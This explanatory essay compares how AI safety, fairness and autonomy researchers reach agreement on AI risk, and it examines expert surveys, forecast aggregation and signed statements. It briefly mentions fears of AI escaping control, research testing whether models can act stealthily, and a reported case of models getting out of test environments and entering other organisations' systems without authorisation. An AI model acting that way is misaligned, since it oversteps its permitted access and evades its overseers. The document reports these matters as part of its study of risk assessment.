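# How AI safety, fairness and autonomy researchers reach agreement on AI risk, and who takes part

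## Three research communities and their different ways of agreeing on risk

Researchers who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) belong to several communities that grew up largely apart. AI safety researchers study catastrophic or uncontrolled behaviour of advanced AI systems. Fair machine learning researchers study unequal or unjust effects of automated decisions, such as scoring loan applicants. Human-in-the-loop autonomy ("autonomy" for short) covers research on robots, vehicles and other automated physical systems that operate with or around people. No instrument can measure how serious an AI risk is, so each community has to reach some consensus about it, meaning general but not necessarily unanimous agreement within the group. The communities differ in whom they ask and what they accept as settling the matter.

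### The harm each community began from

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces the origins of AI safety to concern about extinction, fair machine learning to concern about inequity, and autonomy research to concern about accidents.

The fear behind AI safety is older than the field. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, finds it in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that ever more efficient machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. A community formed around such worries from the early 2000s. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly. Many members feared that AI would escape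 its designers' control and end human life. But the field has always worked on other problems too, and the fear of extinction probably explains why people joined better than it describes their daily work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research programme, dealt with accidents in machine learning systems. It noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group working on very advanced AI, had not focused much on modern machine learning.

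Research on fair machine learning started from systems already in use. A machine learning program finds statistical patterns in data, and its builders usually judge it by how accurately it predicts, but acting on an accurate prediction can still cause harm. Data mining researchers had begun to worry about bias when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of racial inequalities in software used in decisions about detention before trial. Around the same time, legal scholars argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. A workshop at a machine learning conference grew into FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Researchers also began writing mathematical criteria for fairness, some of which no system can satisfy at the same time.

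Technicians operated many of the earliest robots by remote control, so robotics has always involved people. Autonomy researchers adopted the study of human factors, which combines engineering psychology, ergonomics and the analysis of accidents. They also adopted the habit of proving that a machine stays within safe limits from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system in a desired state, and the habit of building in backup parts from aerospace. Andrus and colleagues created this grouping themselves to cover both human-robot interaction and automated infrastructure, and they call their identification of it more speculative than that of the other two.

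### Four axes of comparison

Four of the same five authors then built a framework on this history in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021). "Sociotechnical" means treating a technology and the people and institutions around it as one system. The paper compares the communities along four axes and gives each community a keyword on each axis. Value is what a community counts as progress. Optimization is how the mathematical problem its researchers pose relates to the outside world. Consensus is how they reach agreement on risk, and who takes part. Failure is what they expect to go wrong and what they do about it.

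| Community | Value | Optimization | Consensus | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Epistemic alignment | Mechanism design | Forecasting | Provable benefit |
| Fair machine learning | Distributive guarantees | Classification | Debate | Contestability |
| Autonomy | Precise control | Reachability | Certification | Stability |

Among the value keywords, "epistemic alignment" means that a system learns what people care about by observing them, and represents what it has not yet learned as probabilities. A "distributive guarantee" is a well-defined computational version of a standard that institutions already use to divide goods or burdens. "Precise control" means that a machine works well among people because its designers know, and can manage, the boundary between machine and people.

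Dean and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate how the three communities approach optimization. An AI safety researcher would model the whole roadway and design incentives that align every road user's behaviour with the desired outcome, which economists call mechanism design. An autonomy researcher would take the laws of motion and the distances between vehicles as given, use reachability analysis to calculate every state that could follow from the present one, and steer the car away from those that end in a crash. Fair machine learning researchers mostly study single classifications at a moment in time, so they might care less about making crashes rare than about recording them rigorously and establishing who is responsible.

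Their attitudes to failure differ accordingly. AI safety researchers want a system that is beneficial by design, even in unforeseen situations, and if it fails, the only recourse is to switch it off. Fair machine learning researchers consider some failure inevitable because "fairness" has no settled meaning, and they want people to be able to contest a decision and have the system revised. Autonomy researchers keep each subsystem's probability of failure low and add redundancy so that the machine can fail safely.

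### Forecasting, debate and certification

To reach agreement on risk, AI safety researchers ask experts when AI will reach some level of ability, such as fully autonomous driving, and use the answers to reason about danger. Fair machine learning researchers debate risk across computer science, law, policy, and science and technology studies (the study of how technology and society shape each other). Autonomy researchers rely on certification, a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets set requirements.

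These methods rely to different degrees on deference, which means accepting a judgement because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons for it. According to Dean and colleagues, forecasting in AI safety favours highly regarded computer scientists, most of them without substantial training in social science. Specialists in policy and ethics also take part, but largely in discussions that start from the forecasts. Researchers in fair machine learning pay particular attention to people with little power, because a harmful technology often reaches them first, and they hold that those affected should be part of the conversation. Practice varies, and Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that the wider field of AI ethics has centred affected communities "with various levels of rigour and success".

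The participants in autonomy are mainly regulators and large manufacturers; Dean and colleagues name the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing. Autonomy researchers borrow from psychology to predict what people near a machine will do, but they have no strong custom of giving non-technical disciplines a say. Once a specification exists, engineers seldom reopen it. Engineers who accept a finished specification are deferring to an institution, so deference in this framework is not limited to one community.

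The three communities also differ in the legal and regulatory traditions they can draw on. Autonomy has a long record of cooperation between government and industry. Fair machine learning researchers can argue from standards in non-discrimination law and theories of social justice. Dean and colleagues name no comparable legal tradition for AI safety, which may partly explain why individual reputations matter so much there.

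The three communities also differ in timescale. AI safety researchers look far ahead, and many assume exponential progress, which makes early work seem urgent even while little appears to be happening. Fair machine learning researchers deal with existing inequalities and with tools close to deployment, such as automated scoring and surveillance. Autonomy researchers, on this account, worry about the instant in which a controller must correct a machine before it becomes unstable. In the companion paper, however, Andrus and colleagues place autonomy between the other two, with both split-second questions and long-term ones about how large numbers of autonomous machines will change human interaction. Largely the same authors placed autonomy differently in two papers from the same year, so the categories are fairly loose.

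### The consumer drone

Dean and colleagues apply their framework to one product, the small consumer camera drone, which they assume will become more autonomous.

An autonomy researcher sees the drone as an object that might hit someone. The researcher defines the system as the drone and its surroundings, including people, and poses a reachability problem whose solution gives a numerical guarantee against collision. An official certification process determines which guarantees the drone needs, and these requirements change when the regulator revises its rules, as the Federal Aviation Administration did to permit delivery at night. Agreement on risk comes before and during deployment. Failure means a crash caused by a mechanical fault or an error in the algorithm.

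AI safety researchers begin to worry when drones plan in terms of goals and might misread what people want. Dean and colleagues have in mind *Slaughterbots*, a film about drones that choose and kill human targets by themselves. Safety researchers would concentrate on the long-run behaviour of drones and swarms, and would try to agree on the dangers by forecasting them strictly before deployment. If they failed, large numbers of drones whose intentions nobody has modelled well could endanger society at large.

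Fair machine learning researchers would ask whom the drone's camera recognises, because a drone that identifies people for payment or monitoring may depend on biased data. The usual remedies are better datasets or corrected algorithms. Debate tends to start after someone identifies an inequity, and ideally the people affected join in after an adverse event. The researchers may also conclude that no correction would be enough and reject the tool altogether, especially for surveillance. The other two accounts focus on how to make the drone safe and include no obvious equivalent to this refusal.

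Dean and colleagues reasoned about what each community would do with a drone, but did not study teams that had worked on one. Their whole framework is also an interpretation, based on the literature and not on measurements. They were in or close to the young fields they described. Two worked in electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, one at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety laboratory, and one at a Harvard centre for the study of the internet and society. They warned that the communities' tastes "are not set in stone", and those tastes may have changed in the five years since.

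Some later work supports their reading of AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues treat forecasting as one of four core sites of the field's culture, alongside online forums and career advice, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises that study as finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. But in *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reports that interviews with 17 AI safety experts revealed more opposition than the interviewers had expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a prominent forecast as the opinion of the field.

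Several of these descriptions are out of date. In 2021 both papers could state that AI safety had no independent conference, but the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first in Paris in February 2025, according to ICT4Peace. The conference is more a venue shared with other fields than one for AI safety alone. The IASEAI proceedings of July 2026 include tests of whether AI models can act stealthily, papers on bias and on simulators for self-driving cars, and a paper that applies control theory to the guardrails of generative AI. Bo and colleagues note that AI safety has also broadened towards governance and the safety of whole systems, though researchers who have measured the separation between safety and ethics still find it wide. The risks that AI safety studies are also not so distant, and include events that an autonomy researcher would recognise as accidents.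 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reports four cases in which models made by Anthropic got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments.

### Agreement on facts, values, definitions and procedures

Forecasters, debaters and certifiers may mean agreement about different things when they speak of consensus. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, the political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) distinguish agreement on values, on beliefs about a policy's effects, and on what to do. Disputes about AI need a fourth category, agreement on definitions.

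**Facts** include the present state of things, forecasts, and claims about causes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but this shared forecast does not resolve most of their dispute. They disagree about whether the gains will spread, whether the losses will correct themselves, and whether a transition that is good on average calls for urgent policy.

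People who agree on **values** can also disagree about risk. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Across all the opposed pairs of arguments on existential risk, Koçak and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the root disagreements (those that do not derive from another disagreement) to forecasts and causal claims, and 11% to values. This finding is suggestive at most, because the speakers were podcast guests, who are not a sample of any research community, and the software had to infer the more than 40% of their value premises that they left unstated.

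People can also agree on a **definition** while disagreeing about the things it applies to. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This definition helps determine which systems a rule covers, but not which systems are dangerous. "Safe" is much harder to define. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that every AI system needs a consensus definition of what safety means for it. They explain the difficulty using the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. There may be an exact number that nobody knows, there may be many legitimate ways to draw the line and no objective ground for preferring one, or "heap" may mean whatever a given community of speakers agrees it means.

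Dobbe and colleagues associate AI safety, whose researchers try to learn human preferences from behaviour, with the idea that the boundary is exact but unknown. They associate much of the work at FAccT with the idea that language sets the boundary. On that reading, the choice of method depends on what people think the problem is. Those who think information is missing will ask for better estimates, while those who think the terms are in dispute will want to debate them. Certification can begin only after somebody has fixed the requirements.

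Agreement on a **procedure or action** requires the fewest shared beliefs. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. They proposed it for researchers with near-term and long-term concerns about AI, although their summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) notes that the real disagreements do not fall neatly into those two camps. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe an even weaker form of agreement called meta-consensus, in which people accept that a rival value is legitimate, or a rival belief credible, without adopting it.

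The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed in September 2026, is an agreement on procedure. The companies agreed to monitor their models, to have an internal team and an external auditor check the monitoring, and to have a board committee oversee both. According to Reuters in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they later set deadlines of the end of the year for having an auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. But the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord* (2026), so two companies can both comply while their auditors test for different things.

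## Expert surveys and signed statements in AI safety

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed on a procedure without having to agree on how dangerous their models are. AI safety researchers have tried to find out how far experts agree on the danger itself, mostly with questionnaires, and advocacy groups have written short statements for experts to sign. Journalists and officials quote these surveys and statements as evidence of what "experts" think, so it matters who those experts were and exactly what they were asked to answer or sign.

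### Whom AI Impacts surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sought the views of "the best experts" on very capable AI. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a brief questionnaire to four groups of experts they had chosen themselves. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, instead invites everyone it can find who has recently published at leading machine learning venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, reports that 352 people answered its first Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, and 738 answered the second in 2022. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, expanded the pool from two conferences to six conferences and journals, and 2,778 people responded. A doctoral student with one accepted paper qualifies on the same terms as a laboratory's chief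 scientist, but most lawyers, sociologists and others who study AI's effects do not qualify because they publish elsewhere.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace describes how the organisers recruited respondents for the 2023 survey. They wrote individually to about 20,000 authors, announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50 each. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept. About 15% of those who received it answered at least one question. To cover many topics in about 15 minutes, the organisers showed most questions only to a random subset of respondents, so those questions had fewer answers. An average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, but some critics took the small totals to mean that people had skipped the questions about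 extinction.

AI Impacts collected the answers to the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies (about 10%), with 1,580 respondents left after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues that supply the sample. Choosing people by where they publish looked neutral in 2016, but it now tends to miss those who work on the most advanced systems. The field also moves so fast that opinions from December 2024 are a poor guide to opinions today.

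### The wording of the extinction questions

The 2023 questionnaire had four questions about catastrophe. In one, respondents judged how good or bad the long-run effects of very capable AI would be, and could assign a probability to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction given as the example. In the other three, which differed slightly, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of these three at random. The table gives the median answers, and a dash means the question was not yet in the survey.

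| Outcome in the question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | – | 5% | 5% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | – | 10% | 10% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | – | – | 5% |

Grace takes the similarity of these medians as a sign that the finding is robust, but the differences between them are odd. A catastrophe caused by human failure to control AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than all kinds together, yet its median is twice as high. Adding a 100-year limit did not change the median. Respondents were assigned a wording at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain these results. Many respondents were probably using round numbers to express how seriously they take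 the risk, rather than working out a probability.

Portfolio reports that the median for the general wording rose to 10% in the 2024 survey, with a mean of 18.3%. The median had doubled in a year, but the mean had risen only slightly, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023. People favour round numbers, so a median tends to jump from one to the next. Across all three wordings in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a small change in opinion, or in who replied, could bring the median back down.

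Individual answers varied widely around both averages. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the chance of the catastrophe at 25% or more. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

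Answers about timing depend even more on wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts put a 50% chance of the first at 2047 and of the second at 2116, although the two events seem nearly identical. The researchers do not know why the dates differ so much. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and only those asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. In the 2024 answers, both dates were earlier, at 2042 and 2098, but still 56 years apart.

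The form of the answer also affected the results. Some respondents received probabilities and supplied the years, which put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away. Others received years and supplied the probabilities, which put the 50% point 34 years away. The published date gives both forms equal weight.

### From many answers to one number

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent to forecast dates by giving three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. For the extinction questions, each person gives a single percentage, and the analyst has to choose how to average them.

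The method of combining experts' estimates matters a great deal when they differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, while the mean is 12.3%. A third method, common among forecasters, is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives about 0.0010, 0.0050, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is about 0.0224, which converts back to a probability of about 2.2% (0.0224/1.0224).

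The methods also react differently when one expert changes their mind:

| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 1% | 12.3% | 2.2% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 1% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 1% | 12.3% | 0.9% |

The median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest estimates of risk are. The mean depends heavily on the highest estimate but barely changes whether the lowest is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both, but a single answer of 0% makes it zero, which is awkward in a survey where some people give that answer.

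No method is correct for every purpose. The median describes a typical respondent. The mean is the right figure for someone who has no idea which of the five to trust and would pick one at random. A reader who sees only "experts put the risk at 12%" cannot tell that four of the five gave a lower number. Tom Adamczewski has since reanalysed the 2023 survey and released the code. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that this lets anyone run their own analysis of the data.

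### How others quote the results

Most people learn of these surveys through headlines. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all said in some form that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There’s A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% a mean, although the mean was about three times as high. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, used a mean, 14.4% for the version of the question limited to 100 years, but described it as the risk of extinction. Both that description and the January headlines omit the second half of the question, about disempowerment.

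That omission may matter more than the choice of average. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction. Several respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, which is some evidence that the share is low. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* quotes Grace as saying that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much more informative than the exact percentage.

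### Grace's replies to the critics

A common suspicion is that people who fear AI are more likely to take the survey. Grace accepts that this is probably true of AI safety researchers, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the median was still 5% among those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". These figures are good evidence against the claim that worried specialists produced the 2023 median. They don't show how the 85% who did not respond would have answered, and Grace lists this kind of bias among the survey's remaining weaknesses. The argument also concerns a median of 5%, and such bias could more easily shift the 2024 median of 10%.

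Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, that most groups responded at similar rates. Some biases were still measurable. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but gave higher probabilities of catastrophe.

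Critics also doubt that people can express small probabilities as percentages. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write "5%" when they mean something closer to "one in a million". Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who gave respondents the odds of some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The respondents' estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated the result, and that a person with a tiny number in mind would round it to 0% or 1%. Her point about rounding is less convincing if many people have no number in mind until the form of the question suggests one.

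Building AI systems does not make anyone good at predicting their effects on society, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Grace defends asking them anyway, because the surveys show that some people working in AI do worry about extinction, which people used to deny, whether or not the estimates are accurate. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and Grace would rather they used the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of one official. She adds that rough estimates like these are often a better reason to study a danger urgently than to act on the exact figures.

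In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having privileged access to the future. They argue that the question also hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and gives respondents no way to say that a different risk concerns them more. That last criticism is only partly fair to AI Impacts, which also asks about other risks, though those answers seldom make headlines.

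### How the sample and the question change the answer

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, asked participants for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question is worded much like the AI Impacts one, and its deadline should lower the figure, yet the median is two and a half times that of the conference authors. Part of the gap may reflect the 14 months between the surveys, but most of it probably reflects who was invited, since, as the organisers acknowledged, people rarely make a career of preventing a catastrophe they consider very unlikely.

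Some readers of the results also questioned whether the group represented AI safety. One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly for their closeness to one cluster of ideas, circulated essays by prominent members of that cluster, and then presented the answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the essays. Participants' estimates ran from 5% to 95%, and they understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% and thought that permanent disempowerment might not be bad. The headline probability also does not show how participants wanted the community's resources spent. They leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, and 73% wanted more spent on the danger of people using AI to seize power.

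Self-selected samples can produce even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Estimates from users of the forecasting website Metaculus are much lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. The Metaculus question leaves out disempowerment, so the wording differs as well as the sample.

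In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a public repository, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. Only 3% of these answers named existential risk, while 11% mentioned malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs.

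The authors conclude that AI researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology, and they offer the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's long-term focus. But a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about something nearer and more certain. The 3% also depends on how the coders defined their categories, since they counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4%. The results of the two surveys are closer than the headlines suggest. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83% of respondents chose the spread of false information, and only 46% chose a powerful AI with badly set goals, according to Portfolio. On this evidence, most researchers in both samples take catastrophe seriously enough to estimate its probability when asked, but do not name it first unprompted.

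Grace thinks the London survey is the weaker of the two. It did not pay participants, did not report any attempt to measure who had not responded, and excluded about 20% of completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, while Grace gives 4%, which is consistent with counting only the responses O'Donovan's team analysed. Each survey drew responses from far fewer than half of AI researchers.

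Familiarity with the arguments may also affect experts' answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), based on another survey of AI experts, reports that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Safety researchers could infer that their colleagues would worry more if they read more. A sceptic could reply that only people who already find the arguments plausible read about them. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

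### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, avoids some of these problems with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute has surveyed the same people every month since June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. It also includes 60 "superforecasters", who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public.

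The Institute can eventually check the answers to most of the questions. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the public's median was 10%. Panellists also write out their reasons. In the first three rounds, the experts' professions made almost no difference to their forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts were statistically significant, not much more than chance would produce. Disagreement within the panel was much larger. The most optimistic quarter of experts predicted that drugs discovered by AI would make up at least 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter predicted 10% or less.

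Broad questions are harder to check, and the Institute initially misreported the answers to one of them. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Because no measurement could establish which scenario had come true, it asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure the candidate will win. The Institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

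Even a panel with a well-documented record cannot demonstrate that its forecasts about extinction are accurate. Accurate forecasts of working hours and drug sales would be a reason to listen to its members about larger dangers, but the skills may not carry over. More formal methods, such as Delphi studies and forecasting tournaments, try to make experts respond to one another's reasons. Neither LEAP's monthly questions nor a single survey requires this.

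### What a signature shows

A signed statement has a simpler procedure than a survey. An organisation drafts a text, usually shows it privately to well-known people, publishes it with their names attached and then invites others to sign. Surveys report how many people declined to take part, but the organisers of an open letter seldom say how many people they approached, so a thousand signatures could come from almost everyone who saw the text or from a small minority. A missing name is equally hard to interpret, because the person may have disagreed, disliked a phrase, feared an employer's reaction or never received the invitation.

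The Asilomar AI Principles are a partial exception. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar in California. Its staff had compiled a list of principles from existing reports, which participants revised before and during the meeting. The organisers then polled the participants and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported. This threshold is demanding and, unlike a count of signatures, reflects the people who said no. But the poll measured agreement only among people the Institute had invited. The high threshold also favours general language, and in one of the principles the participants acknowledged that there was no consensus about how capable AI could become.

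In March 2023 the same institute published a letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The list included some people who had never signed, such as Yann LeCun, until the organisers began checking names more carefully.

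The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, in support of its warning about AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply within days. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They wanted regulation that would make companies transparent about their systems and accountable for the results, and they wanted the people AI harms most to help shape it. The exchange exposed a weakness in signed letters, since the drafters could cite the paper in support without consulting the people who wrote it, who could then respond only with a statement of their own.

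Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, reduced the message to one sentence, which put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war and called reducing it a global priority. The center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the short text was meant to make this easier. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence gives no probability, cause or remedy, which made it easy to sign for people who would later disagree about much else, including whether to keep building more powerful systems.

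Unlike an anonymous survey, a signed statement can still let others discuss a fear with less risk to their reputations, because respected researchers have already expressed it publicly. The discussion that follows is evidence of what people are willing to say, which may change faster than what they believe.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely, as well as strong public support. Its signatories, who later numbered more than 100,000, included the AI researchers Hinton and Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement did not specify whose agreement would count towards scientific consensus, what share would be enough or who would measure it. Under the 90% threshold used at Asilomar,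 a fairly small group of dissenting scientists could keep the ban in place indefinitely, while a simple majority rule could let development resume when nearly half of the scientists still thought it unsafe.

### Whether AI safety still relies on deference

Dean and colleagues wrote in 2021 that forecasting in AI safety favours highly regarded computer scientists. Much of what happened in September 2026 fits that description, as the most prominent warnings came from individuals. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, an estimate that made news largely because of who held it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) took its title from that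 figure, and its summary attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" rather than to Hubinger alone. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported support from other prominent figures, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

Soon afterwards, the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade acknowledged that it found participants through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and that safety teams were overrepresented. The participants, like the signatories of an open letter, are therefore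 not a representative sample, although the interviews give viewers some of the speakers' reasons.

Research also uses personal estimates like these. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from well-known people, ranging from less than 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. With a range this wide, the answer a reader gets by deferring to an expert depends on which expert they choose. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the risk into four component probabilities. Its authors knew of no expert estimates for these, so they used illustrative values and compared some of the totals with the published opinions of LeCun and of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

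The surveys rely on a weaker kind of deference. AI Impacts gives famous researchers' answers no more weight than anyone else's, so a reader who accepts its median defers to the profession rather than to its most famous members. LEAP departs further from the 2021 description because it includes economists and policy specialists, it records respondents' reasons, and many of its forecasts can later be checked against events. Still, the experts in both surveys qualify through their professional standing, and neither survey gives a special role to people affected by AI.

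Some experts object to relying on expert opinion at all. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, and that otherwise it starts to resemble a religious argument. Forecasts of extinction within a decade are hard to test this way because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one, though the steps leading to extinction are easier to test. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the people Palisade interviewed, gave viewers a simpler reason not to defer to her, which is that a laboratory pays her salary.

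## Structured procedures for experts who disagree

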